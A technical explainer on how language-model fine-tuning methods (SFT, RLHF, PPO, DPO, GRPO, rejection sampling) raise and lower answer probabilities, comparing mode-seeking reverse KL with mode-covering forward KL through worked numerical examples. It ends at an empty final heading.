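# Mode-seeking losses and the trade-off between on-policy and off-policy gradients in language-model alignment

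## How fine-tuning raises and lowers the probability of answers

A large language model assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt and produces text by sampling from those probabilities. Pre-training on a large body of text sets the initial probabilities. Developers then fine-tune the model on a smaller amount of data that reflects some judgement of quality, such as answers people wrote carefully, comparisons in which someone picked the better of two answers, or automatic checks that a calculation is correct. Alignment here means fine-tuning intended to make the model's answers agree with what people want.

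Fine-tuning methods all make some answers more probable and others less, and two choices shape the result. A developer can only raise the probability of good answers, or can also lower the probability of bad ones. The answers can come from the current model or from another source, such as an older version, a different model or a person. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, argued that the two choices are related because sampling from the current model and pushing down bad answers both tend to make training "mode-seeking", meaning that probability gathers quickly on some of the good answers instead of spreading over all of them. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much the other good answers matter.

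### The update and the softmax rule

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains by trial and reward, has a word for a system that chooses among actions with certain probabilities: a policy. A language model is a policy over answers. It builds each answer from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every position the network computes a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is the product of its token probabilities, so its log-probability is a sum:

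log π(y | x) = log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + log π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) + …

Training changes the network's parameters θ. For each answer in a batch, the computer finds the gradient of the log-probability, which is the direction in parameter space that raises it fastest. It multiplies that gradient by a weight and adds up the results:

change in θ = step size × Σ w(y) ∇ log π(y | x), summed over the answers y in the batch

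*DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper in which DeepSeek introduced the GRPO algorithm, puts half a dozen training methods into this form. The methods differ only in their "data source", which supplies the answers, and their "gradient coefficient", which supplies the weight. A positive weight gives a positive gradient, an update that raises the answer's log-probability, and a negative weight gives a negative gradient, which lowers it.

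What such an update does to the other answers follows from the softmax. Suppose for simplicity that every complete answer has a logit z of its own. Then

log π(y) = z_y − log Σ exp(z_k), summed over all answers k.

Now differentiate with respect to one logit z_k. The first term contributes 1 if k is the trained answer y and 0 otherwise. The second contributes exp(z_k) divided by the total, which is just the probability of k. Hence

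∂ log π(y) / ∂z_k = (1 if k = y, else 0) − π(k).

A unit positive gradient on an answer y raises y's logit by 1 − π(y) and lowers the logit of every other answer y′ by its probability, π(y′). A unit negative gradient makes the opposite changes. In both cases the changes sum to zero. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) derives the same expression for token logits at each position of the answer.

In real networks, answers share parameters, so an update that raises the probability of one answer can also raise the probability of similar answers. The simplification leaves this out by giving each answer its own logit.

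### An example with four answers

In this example, a prompt has four possible answers, each with an independent logit, and the step size is 1. Answers A and B are good, and C and D are bad. The table gives their starting probabilities and the effect of two separate updates, each starting from those probabilities.

| Answer | Quality | Probability at the start | Logit change from a positive gradient on B | Probability after that update | Logit change from a negative gradient on C |
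|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | good | 0.60 | −0.60 | 0.40 | +0.60 |
| B | good | 0.10 | +0.90 | 0.30 | +0.10 |
| C | bad | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.24 | −0.75 |
| D | bad | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.06 | +0.05 |

Raising B triples its probability, and nearly all of the gain comes from A, the other good answer, because A had the most probability to lose. C's probability barely changes. D's rises slightly even though its logit fell, because the logits of A and C fell further and the softmax depends only on the differences between logits. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025), a study of next-token training, describes how raising the correct token forces the probabilities of competing tokens down through the softmax. This is true of the competitors' total probability, but not necessarily of each competitor's.

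The negative gradient on C lowers the probability of C from 0.25 to about 0.09. It also raises the other logits unevenly. The logit of A, which was already the most likely answer, rises twelve times as much as that of D.

### The common methods and their weights

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest method. People or another model supply the answers, and training maximises the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) writes this objective in the same form as the one for pre-training. Every answer has weight 1. Rejection sampling fine-tuning is similar, but it draws answers from the model, checks them and trains only on the correct ones, so correct answers have weight 1 and the rest have weight 0. Neither method uses negative weights, so an answer's probability falls only because the probability of other answers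 rises.

Good answers to copy are often scarcer than opinions about which of two answers is better. Developers turn such comparisons into numbers with a reward model, a second network that scores answers. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards; a difference of 1 means a preference about 73% of the time. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the policy to earn high scores. Since the reward model makes mistakes that a policy can exploit, developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the reference model, the model as it was before this stage of fine-tuning:

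maximise: average reward − β KL(π || π_ref)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another, averaged here over the policy's own answers. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty.

The oldest algorithm for this goal is REINFORCE. It samples answers from the current policy, scores them, takes one gradient step and discards them. If it used raw rewards as weights and all the rewards were positive, it would push every sampled answer upwards, though it would push bad answers less. In practice, the algorithm first subtracts a baseline, an estimate of the expected reward on that prompt. The remainder is the advantage, which is negative for answers that score below the baseline. Suppose good answers in the example earn 1 and bad answers earn 0. The policy's average reward is then 0.70. Using that as the baseline, A and B have an advantage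 of +0.30, and C and D have an advantage of −0.70.

When answers are sampled from the current policy, the bad answers become less likely on average with or without a baseline. Weights of 1 and 0 produce the same expected logit changes as weights of +0.30 and −0.70: +0.18 for A, +0.03 for B, −0.175 for C and −0.035 for D. Subtracting a constant from every weight has no effect in expectation because the softmax changes, averaged over the policy's own probabilities, cancel exactly. The baseline reduces the noise in each batch. If the answers come from another source, the constant no longer cancels, and using negative weights changes the expected direction of training as well as its noise.

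Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which OpenAI used for its InstructGPT models in 2022, extends REINFORCE. It learns the baseline with a value function, typically another network about as large as the policy, and it can take several gradient steps on the same batch of answers. After the first step, those answers come from a slightly outdated policy, so PPO multiplies each token's advantage by an importance weight, which is the token's current probability divided by its probability when sampled. PPO also clips this product, so that a token's gradient becomes zero once its weight rises above 1 + ε with a positive advantage or falls below 1 − ε with a negative one, where ε is a small constant.

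Direct preference optimization (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. It trains on stored pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer, and computes the reward of an answer y from the policy itself, as β[log π(y) − log π_ref(y)]. Let Δ be the log-ratio log π − log π_ref of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one. The loss is −log σ(βΔ), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. *The Alignment Paradox* differentiates this loss step by step and shows that the preferred answer has a weight of βσ(−βΔ) in the update. The rejected answer has the same weight with a minus sign, so the loss has a built-in negative gradient and uses no baseline. At the start Δ is 0 and the weights are +β/2 and −β/2. They shrink toward 0 as the policy learns to separate the pair. In the four-answer example, a DPO step on the pair B and C raises B's logit and lowers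 C's by the same amount. The logits of A and D don't change, because the softmax terms cancel.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) returns to sampling but drops the value function. For each prompt it draws a group of answers from the policy and computes

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

GRPO computes its baseline from the group of samples for each prompt, so it often uses far more samples per prompt than PPO, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question and scored them with a reward model. Much later work on mathematics and code replaces the reward model with a verifiable reward, which is computed by checking the output. In the common binary version, described in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026),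 the reward is 1 for an answer equivalent to the correct one and 0 otherwise. Yang and colleagues write that GRPO and PPO dominate current training pipelines.

Suppose GRPO draws twenty answers in the example, in proportion to their probabilities: twelve A, two B, five C and one D. Fourteen are correct, so the mean reward is 0.70 and the standard deviation is about 0.46. Each correct answer has an advantage of about +0.65 and each wrong one about −1.53. If the answers in a group are all correct or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the group contributes only through the KL penalty.

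That penalty is a second, smaller source of negative weights. GRPO puts it in the loss, where it adds β(π_ref/π − 1) to the weight of each token. If a token is twice as probable as it was under the reference model, this adds −0.5β, or −0.02 with the β that *DeepSeekMath* used. That is small compared with an advantage of −1.53, but it also pushes down the probability of good tokens.

Tajwar and colleagues sorted the methods by whether they sample from the current policy, take more than one step on a sample, and multiply any gradient by a negative number. The table follows their classification and adds a row for GRPO and a column for the weights. Pref-FT and Binary FeedMe are forms of SFT on preferred answers, and IPO is a variant of DPO with a different loss on the same pairs. Best-of-N trains on the highest-scoring of N answers and ReST on a top-scoring subset, while reward-weighted regression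 (RWR) keeps all the answers and weights each by the exponential of its reward.

| Method | On-policy data | More than one step per sample | Negative gradient | Where the weight comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pref-FT, Binary FeedMe | no | not applicable | no | 1 for each preferred answer |
| Offline RWR, offline best-of-N | no | not applicable | no | filter or exponential of the reward |
| ReST, RWR, online best-of-N | yes | yes | no | filter or exponential of the reward |
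| DPO, IPO | no | not applicable | yes | preferred answer positive, rejected answer negative |
| REINFORCE | yes | no | yes | reward minus baseline |
| PPO | yes | yes | yes | reward minus learned baseline |
| GRPO | yes | optional | yes | reward minus group mean, rescaled |

PPO's data is strictly on-policy only for the first step on each batch. The same is true of GRPO when it reuses samples, though *DeepSeekMath* made a single update after each round of sampling.

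### On-policy is not the same as online

On-policy data are answers sampled from the current model at each update, and all other data are off-policy. Training is online if it keeps collecting new answers and offline if it uses a fixed dataset. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang et al., 2026) keeps the two distinctions separate, and mixed cases show why. A developer who asks a stronger model for fresh answers every day trains online but off-policy. Training on a fixed set of answers sampled from the reference model is offline, but it is on-policy for the first update only, because that update changes the policy.

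Papers use the terms "online", "offline" and "on-policy" loosely. *DeepSeekMath* uses "online sampling" for what this report calls on-policy data. Tajwar and colleagues count even PPO as a kind of offline reinforcement learning when a frozen reward model scores the answers, because no new human judgement is added even though the answers are new.

### Entropy and Pass@k

Studies of variety mainly use two measures. Entropy, H = −Σ π(y) log π(y), measures how spread out a distribution is. It is zero when one answer has all the probability and highest when all answers are equally likely. The four-answer policy has an entropy of 1.03 with natural logarithms, against a maximum of 1.39. Entropy does not distinguish between good and bad variety. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) derives the gradient of entropy with respect to the logits, which lowers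 the logits of tokens whose log-probability is above the policy's average and raises those of tokens below it. In the four-answer example, this gradient lowers A and raises B, but it also raises C and D.

Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. For a single problem where each sample is correct with probability p, Pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, so the four-answer policy passes 70% of the time with one sample and 99% with four. The measure becomes informative over a set of problems. If a model solves one problem with probability 0.70 and another with probability 0.10, its Pass@1 is 0.40 and its Pass@16 is about 0.91. If training then raises the first probability to 1 and lowers the second to 0, Pass@1 rises to 0.50 but Pass@16 falls to 0.50.

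Pass@k also has a limitation, because it requires only one correct answer among the k samples. If training moved all the probability in the example to A, Pass@k on that prompt would be perfect for every k, even though the model would no longer produce B.

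## Forward and reverse KL as training objectives

Fine-tuning moves a policy towards a target distribution over answers, whether or not anyone writes the target down. In supervised fine-tuning, the target is the distribution of answers in the dataset. In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, it is the reference model reweighted by reward, as derived below. Training also needs a measure of the distance between policy and target. The KL divergence supplies two, because its value depends on which distribution comes first. With q for the target and π for the policy:

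forward KL: KL(q || π) = Σ q(y) log [q(y) / π(y)]

reverse KL: KL(π || q) = Σ π(y) log [π(y) / q(y)]

Both sums run over all answers, and both are zero only when the policy equals the target. Forward KL averages over the target's answers, so it is large when the policy rarely gives an answer that is likely under the target, and infinite when the policy never gives it. Reverse KL averages over the policy's answers, so it is large when the policy often gives answers that are unlikely under the target. An answer that the policy never gives adds nothing to reverse KL, even if it is likely under the target.

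### A policy too simple for its target

Suppose the target in the four-answer example assigns probability 0.45 to each of the good answers, A and B, and 0.05 to each of the bad answers, C and D, and that the policy can take only two shapes, even or peaked.

| Policy | A | B | C | D | Forward KL to the target | Reverse KL to the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
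| Peaked | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.43 |

Minimising forward KL selects the even policy, which gives both good answers but is wrong half the time. Minimising reverse KL selects the peaked policy, which is wrong only 10% of the time but almost never gives B.

Most of the literature comparing forward and reverse KL concerns distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce a teacher model's output distribution. *Explain in Your Own Words* (2026) illustrates the difference with a teacher whose distribution has two peaks, or modes, and a student that can have only one. Under forward KL, the student spreads out to cover both peaks and the region between them, which is called mode-covering behavior. Under reverse KL, it fits one peak closely, which is called mode-seeking. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026), which credits the explanation to Minka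 (2005), warns that a mode-covering student may become too diffuse if its capacity is limited.

### A policy that can match its target

If the policy can represent the target exactly, both losses lead to the same final policy. *SelecTKD* (2025) proves that each divergence has a single minimum, at π = q. A policy with an independent logit for every answer can represent any target that gives each answer some probability, so with enough training either loss would bring the four-answer policy to 0.45, 0.45, 0.05 and 0.05.

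However, the paths there can differ greatly. Under reverse KL, the gradient on an answer's logit is proportional to the answer's current probability. If B started at 0.001 instead of 0.10, with the difference going to A, the first step would raise B's logit by 0.449 under forward KL and by about 0.007 under reverse KL. A reverse KL training run that stops early could leave B's probability close to zero, even though the minimum of the loss gives B almost half the probability.

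### Reward maximisation with a KL penalty

Let J(π) be the RLHF objective from the previous section, the policy's average reward r(y) minus β KL(π || π_ref). Maximising it is the same as minimising a reverse KL to a different distribution. Define

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log [π*(y) / π_ref(y)] + β log Z.

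Now put this into J and write out the KL penalty as an average over π. The two terms in log π_ref cancel, leaving

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π || π*).

Z does not depend on the policy, so the policy that maximises J also minimises the reverse KL to π*. With β = 1 and rewards of 1 for good answers and 0 for bad ones, log Z in the example is about 0.79. The starting policy has J = 0.70, so its reverse KL to the target is 0.09.

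The KL penalty is older than RLHF. Jaques and colleagues used it to fine-tune sequence models in 2017, and Ziegler and colleagues applied it to language models trained on human preferences in 2019. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) sets out the equivalence for language models, drawing on earlier work that treats control as an inference problem. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof that keeps β throughout. In the Bayesian reading, the reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and π* is the posterior that training approximates.

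Korbak and colleagues used this result to argue against treating the penalty as an optional safeguard. Without it, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the answer or answers with the highest reward. Neither better exploration nor a perfect reward function would prevent this, because nothing in the objective rewards preserving the rest of the distribution. They also cited Generative Distributional Control (GDC), which minimises forward KL to a target of this kind and obtains results comparable to KL-penalised RL. They concluded that RLHF succeeds because it moves the model towards a well-chosen distribution, and that reward maximisation itself contributes little. The GDC result also suggests that the direction of the KL can matter less than the choice of target. Variety can be lost because the target has little to begin with, or because training approximates a varied target badly.

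### Which methods minimise which divergence

Tajwar and colleagues used the two divergences to explain why on-policy sampling and negative gradients have similar effects. Their Lemma 6.1 states that on-policy RL minimises a reverse KL to the optimal policy and is therefore mode-seeking. The proof is the derivation above. The lemma also covers on-policy weighted likelihood, which samples from the current policy and trains only with positive weights, but for this method the proof assumes the same objective without deriving it. The method fits that objective less closely than the lemma suggests, because with weights of exp(r/β), a single on-policy step follows the gradient of the policy's average exp(r/β), which contains no KL penalty.

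Lemma 6.3 concerns offline methods that draw answers from the reference model and maximise their log-probability with non-negative weights F(y). Multiply π_ref(y) by F(y) and rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1. The result is a distribution π̃, and the loss for a prompt equals

Z_F × KL(π̃ || π) + a constant,

where Z_F is the average weight under the reference model. This is a forward KL, and prompts with a higher average weight count for more. If the weights are exp(r/β), then π̃ is exactly π*. Offline reward-weighted regression and KL-penalised RL then have the same target and differ only in the direction of the divergence. If the weights are 1 for good answers and 0 for bad ones, π̃ is the reference model restricted to good answers, which in the example means about 0.86 for A and 0.14 for B.

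DPO and similar contrastive methods do not minimise reverse KL on their fixed datasets, so Lemma 6.2 instead analyses an update that adds c₁ times the gradient of the preferred answer's log-probability and subtracts c₂ times the gradient of the rejected answer's. According to the lemma, for any model at any point in training, there is some dataset of pairs for which the gap between the two log-probabilities after the update is at least as large with the negative term as without it. If the two gradients also have a zero or negative inner product, the negative term makes the preferred answer more probable and the rejected one less probable than they would otherwise be.

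The proof works because the gradient of log π averages to zero over the policy's own answers, so at least one rejected answer must satisfy the inequality. It does not follow that the rejected answers in a real dataset will do so. With independent logits, the inner product for two different answers w and l is

Σ π(k)² − π(w) − π(l), summed over all answers k.

The sum of squares in the example is 0.435. The inner product is −0.415 when A is preferred over C, so the condition holds, but it is +0.085 when B is preferred over C, so the condition fails. In that case, the negative gradient on C, applied alone with a step size of 1, lowers B from 0.10 to about 0.08. The condition would hold for B only if the rejected answer were A, the other good answer.

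Lemma 6.2 also covers only the gap between the two answers in a pair, and a wider gap does not by itself mean that probability concentrates on a mode. The argument that contrastive methods are mode-seeking depends on the softmax rule, under which a negative gradient on one answer raises the logits of the others in proportion to their current probabilities. The same negative gradient on C raises A's probability from 0.60 to about 0.80.

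### One gradient step under each divergence

For a policy with independent logits, Lemma 6.4 gives the change in the logit of answer y after one gradient step of size η:

forward KL: η [q(y) − π(y)]

reverse KL: η π(y) [log (q(y) / π(y)) + KL(π || q)]

Both formulas match methods from the previous section. The forward step is the average effect of supervised fine-tuning on answers drawn from the target. The reverse step is REINFORCE with log(q/π) as the reward. The average of that reward over the policy is −KL(π || q), so the term in square brackets is an advantage. Reverse KL therefore uses samples from the current policy and gives some of them negative weights.

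The next table applies one step of each objective to the four-answer policy. The target gives A and B equal probability. A KL-penalised objective would produce this target only if B's reward exceeded A's by β log 6, because π* keeps the reference model's ratio between A and B when their rewards are equal.

| Answer | Start | Target | Logit change, forward KL | Probability after | Logit change, reverse KL | Probability after |
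|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (good) | 0.60 | 0.45 | −0.15 | 0.57 | +0.08 | 0.65 |
| B (good) | 0.10 | 0.45 | +0.35 | 0.16 | +0.19 | 0.12 |
| C (bad) | 0.25 | 0.05 | −0.20 | 0.22 | −0.30 | 0.18 |
| D (bad) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.05 | +0.02 | 0.05 |

Reverse KL raises A even though A is already above its target. A's log-ratio to the target, log(0.60/0.45), is 0.29, while the average over the policy is 0.42, mostly because C has five times its target probability. A's advantage is the average minus its own log-ratio, about +0.14. This is multiplied by A's high probability, so A's logit rises noticeably. B's advantage is fourteen times as large, but B is one-sixth as probable, so its logit rises only a little more than twice as much.

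One reverse KL step raises the total probability of good answers from 0.70 to 0.77, while one forward KL step raises it to 0.72. But the reverse step leaves the policy less even, with A 5.4 times as likely as B, compared with 3.6 times after the forward step. The overshoot is brief in this example, as A starts to fall at the second reverse step. After three steps, the policy is about (0.62, 0.19, 0.14, 0.05) under reverse KL and (0.49, 0.28, 0.17, 0.06) under forward KL.

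Theorem 6.5 generalises from such cases by comparing what one step does to a pair of answers. It has three parts.

1. Two answers are equally probable now but have different targets. Reverse KL separates them more than forward KL does, provided their current probability is high enough. If both are at 0.20 and their targets are 0.30 and 0.10, the gap between their logits grows by 0.22 under reverse KL and 0.20 under forward KL.
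2. Two answers have the same target, well above their current probabilities. Forward KL gives the larger push to the less probable one, while reverse KL can favour the more probable one. Take answers at 0.10 and 0.02, each with a target of 0.40, while a third answer has the remaining 0.88. The logit changes are +0.30 and +0.38 under forward KL and +0.25 and +0.08 under reverse KL.
3. Two answers have the same target, well below their current probabilities. Reverse KL concentrates its push on the more probable one. For answers at 0.50 and 0.10 with targets of 0.01, and a third answer with the rest, the changes are −0.49 and −0.09 under forward KL and −1.04 and −0.05 under reverse KL.

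The proof of the first part requires the current probability to exceed a value between the two targets, about 0.18 in the example given there. If both answers were at 0.02, the gap would grow by 0.20 under forward KL and by 0.02 under reverse KL. Reverse KL moves probability quickly among answers that the policy already gives often, and slowly among rare ones.

The theorem also assumes an independent logit for each answer, which real networks do not have. It describes a single step with the exact gradient, whereas real training estimates the gradient from samples. It gives both losses the same step size. A developer could speed up forward KL by using a larger step size, but no step size would make the first forward step raise A's logit. Tajwar and colleagues acknowledge that both losses reach the target in this setting if training continues long enough. They study intermediate steps because,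 they argue, developers often stop early to avoid overfitting. In experiments, they found that on-policy sampling and negative gradients help most when the best answers are unlikely under the reference model.

### Whether the contrast holds for language models

According to *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026), Wu, Tao and colleagues argued in *Rethinking Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* (2024) that forward and reverse KL reach the same optimum and differ mainly early in training. The 2026 paper replies that this equivalence assumes a student with enough capacity and an optimiser that finds the global minimum, and that neither assumption usually holds. A small student cannot match its teacher across a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens. Forward KL still trains it to match the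 teacher on all of them, including the long tail of unlikely tokens, while reverse KL directs most of the learning to the likely ones.

Both sides accept the mathematics but disagree about how close real training comes to the shared optimum. Experiments suggest that training often stays far enough from it for the direction of the KL to matter. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) varied the divergence separately from the source of the prefixes, the partial answers after which the student learns to predict the next token. Reverse KL gave higher average accuracy than forward KL with both sources, at every answer length and teacher size tested. With answers of up to 4,096 tokens, however, it drove the student's entropy close to zero and gave a lower average Pass@k than forward KL.

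The loss of entropy also affected later training. During GRPO, one student distilled with reverse KL fell from roughly 45% to about 36% on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, while its counterpart trained with forward KL rose from around 40% to about 45%. This is a single example, but the study found more broadly that students trained with reverse KL were more likely to stall or get worse under GRPO.

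The accuracy advantage of reverse KL also depends on the temperature, a number that divides the logits before the softmax, so that higher values flatten the distribution. In *Rethinking the Role of Temperature in Large Language Model Distillation*, Luong and Chen (2026) found that reverse KL did better at a temperature of 1, the setting used in many earlier comparisons. At higher temperatures, forward KL did better across their instruction-following benchmarks. They attribute this to the flatter teacher distribution, which adds information about less likely tokens to the forward KL gradient but mostly rescales the reverse KL gradient. In October 2026, *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) described the behaviour of these divergences in language models as not yet well understood.

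### The KL penalty in code

The equivalence between KL-penalised RL and reverse KL also assumes that training follows the gradient of the penalty as written. No program can sum over every possible answer, so the code estimates the penalty from the tokens that the policy samples. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, studied the two common estimates. With ρ = π_ref/π for the sampled token, they are

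K1 = −log ρ

K3 = ρ − 1 − log ρ.

Both estimates have the correct average, and K3 usually varies less from sample to sample. But an estimate with the correct average may not have the correct average gradient. Changing the policy changes both the estimate for each sampled answer and how often the policy samples that answer. Subtracting the estimate from the reward treats it as a fixed number, so the gradient captures only the second effect. Adding the estimate to the loss and differentiating it captures only the first. The table gives the average on-policy gradient and the training outcome for each case.

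| Estimate | Where the code puts it | What the average gradient minimises | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | reward | reverse KL to the reference model | stable |
| K1 | loss | nothing, since the average gradient is zero | unstable at several values of β |
| K3 | reward | reverse KL minus a token-level forward KL | partial or complete collapse |
| K3 | loss | token-level forward KL | stable |

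The last row is GRPO's penalty, which adds β(ρ − 1) to each token's weight. The −1 has no effect on average. Sampling a token from the policy and weighting it by ρ = π_ref/π is equivalent, on average, to sampling it from the reference model, so the penalty acts like supervised fine-tuning on the reference model's next tokens, after prefixes that the policy wrote. Suppose training has cut a token's probability from 0.10 under the reference model to 0.001. When the policy samples that token, GRPO's penalty adds 99β to its weight, whereas K1 in the reward would add 4.6β. GRPO's penalty thus adds much more weight to tokens that the policy has nearly dropped, as expected of a mode-covering loss, and the reverse-KL equivalence does not strictly apply to it.

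The sign in the third row may help explain the collapse. Subtracting K3 from the reward lowers the reverse KL but raises the token-level forward KL, so the policy moves away from the reference model as measured by forward KL. Shah and colleagues themselves suggest that high bias and variance caused the collapse.

Shah and colleagues compared the two stable versions, K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss, by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems. K1 in the reward gave higher scores for both models. At β = 0.05, its average relative advantage for Qwen was about 6% on mathematics and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology questions, while for Llama it was about 16% and 4%. Some of this advantage may come from the strength of the penalty, since the same β restrains the policy by different amounts in the two versions and lower values of β generally gave better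 scores. K1 in the reward also left the policy with lower entropy, while K3 in the loss kept the forward KL to the reference model lower. Both differences fit the textbook contrast between reverse and forward KL, though Shah and colleagues say that they do not directly explain the scores.

When the training answers came from policies several updates old, none of the four versions of the KL penalty had the correct gradient, but the two stable ones still prevented instability that appeared without a penalty. On an on-policy code-reasoning task, however, training with no KL penalty performed best. Without the penalty, π* is no longer the target, and Korbak and colleagues showed that the optimal policy then gives only the highest-reward answers.

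## Training on good answers only

The simplest way to fine-tune a language model is to collect good answers and raise their probability, without any negative gradients. In the four-answer example, one positive gradient on A changes the probabilities from (0.60, 0.10, 0.25, 0.05) to about (0.73, 0.07, 0.16, 0.04). The bad answers C and D become less likely, but so does the good answer B, because the update uses no information about the quality of B, C or D.

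### Where the good answers come from

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on answers written by people or a stronger model. A developer who has comparisons between answers can also train on the preferred ones and ignore the rejected ones.

Rejection sampling fine-tuning (RFT) doesn't require anyone to write the training answers. The developer samples several answers per prompt from the model, checks them and trains the model on the correct ones. If the check gives a numerical score, the developer can keep the answers that score above a threshold, as in *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), or keep the best of N samples. Best-of-N depends only on the ranking of the answers, so the scale of the scores doesn't matter. But if all N answers are bad, it still keeps one, whereas a threshold would reject them all.

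Reward-weighted regression weights each answer by exp(r/β) and has no cut-off. With β = 1 and rewards of 1 and 0, good answers get a weight of 2.72 and bad ones get 1, so the gradient still pushes up the probability of bad answers in the batch. With β = 0.25 the ratio is about 55 to 1, which is close to filtering out the bad answers.

An improved model produces better samples, which suggests repeating the process. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *RAFT*, sampled K answers per prompt, kept the one with the highest reward, fine-tuned the current model on these and started again. Gulcehre and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, used each batch of samples for several rounds of training with a rising reward threshold, and applied the method to machine translation. Expert iteration, which dates from 2017, uses search to find better answers than the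 policy would give unaided, then trains the policy to imitate them.

Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, showed that these methods are all forms of expectation-maximisation, a general procedure for fitting models in two alternating steps. Let O be the event that an answer counts as good, with a probability p(O | y) that rises with the reward. For any distribution q over answers,

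log Σ π(y) p(O | y) ≥ Σ q(y) log p(O | y) − KL(q || π).

The first step holds the policy fixed and chooses the q that maximises the right-hand side. This q is proportional to π(y) p(O | y). In practice, this means sampling from the policy and filtering or reweighting the samples by reward. The second step holds q fixed and trains the policy to minimise KL(q || π), a forward KL. Neither step can lower the right-hand side.

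If the second step reached its exact optimum in the four-answer example, filtering would give (0.86, 0.14, 0, 0) after one round, and later rounds would change nothing. Reward-weighted regression with β = 1 would give about (0.74, 0.12, 0.11, 0.02) after one round and remove the bad answers gradually over later rounds, since n rounds have the same effect as one round with β/n. Both methods keep A six times as likely as B. In practice, each round uses a limited number of samples, so it can also lose a rare good answer by chance.

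Singh and colleagues tested their version, ReST-EM, which restarts from the original pre-trained model in every round to limit drift, on Google's PaLM 2 models. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the larger model reached 41.9% after three rounds, compared with 40.3% after a single round with three times as many samples per problem. On APPS, a smaller set of programming problems, most of the gain came in the first round, and the second lowered the test score, probably because of overfitting. When they trained on one solution for each of about 5,000 MATH questions, the model's own correct solutions were better training data than human-written ones.

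### The same update as a policy gradient

Reinforcement learning maximises the average reward J = Σ π(y) r(y), whose gradient is

∇J = Σ π(y) r(y) ∇ log π(y).

With rewards of 1 and 0, the wrong answers drop out of the sum and the correct ones have weight 1, so one step of rejection sampling on fresh answers is a REINFORCE step without a baseline. In the example, B's logit falls whenever the policy samples A, but the policy samples B one time in ten and each such step raises B's logit by 0.90, so the logit rises on average.

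The scaling depends on what the code divides the sum by. Dividing by the number of answers sampled gives ∇J. Dividing each prompt's sum by its number of correct answers gives ∇J/J on average, which is the gradient of log J. If the model solves a prompt 10% of the time, the second choice gives that prompt's gradient ten times as much weight as the first.

After the first step, the stored answers come from an older policy, and the equivalence no longer holds exactly. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, describe training on filtered data as maximising a lower bound on J. One way to obtain such a bound is to write μ for the behaviour policy and use the inequality u ≥ 1 + log u with u = π/μ:

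J = Σ μ(y) r(y) [π(y)/μ(y)] ≥ Σ μ(y) r(y) [1 + log (π(y)/μ(y))].

On the right-hand side, only the filtered log-likelihood changes during training. The two sides are equal when π = μ and move apart as the policy changes. Qin and Springenberg tighten their bound with importance weights.

*RL in Name Only?* (2025) shows that, with binary rewards and no clipping or KL penalty, GRPO reduces to weighted supervised learning on both correct and incorrect answers.

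The same algebra applies to answers from people or other models. If the demonstrations have distribution q, then Σ q ∇ log π = Σ π (q/π) ∇ log π, so supervised fine-tuning behaves like a policy gradient with a reward of q/π. This implicit reward is largest for demonstrated answers that the policy rarely gives. *On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) argues that the implicit reward limits how well fine-tuned models generalise. The paper's remedy, DFT, multiplies each token's loss by the token's current probability. If B were a single token, a DFT step on it would raise its logit by 0.09 instead of 0.90. DFT thus avoids large updates on unfamiliar answers, but the policy also learns those answers more slowly.

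*Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) instead restores a baseline by subtracting the model's current success rate on the prompt. A demonstration has a weight of 0.05 if the model already succeeds 95% of the time and 0.90 if it succeeds 10% of the time. The weight is never negative.

### When developers use it

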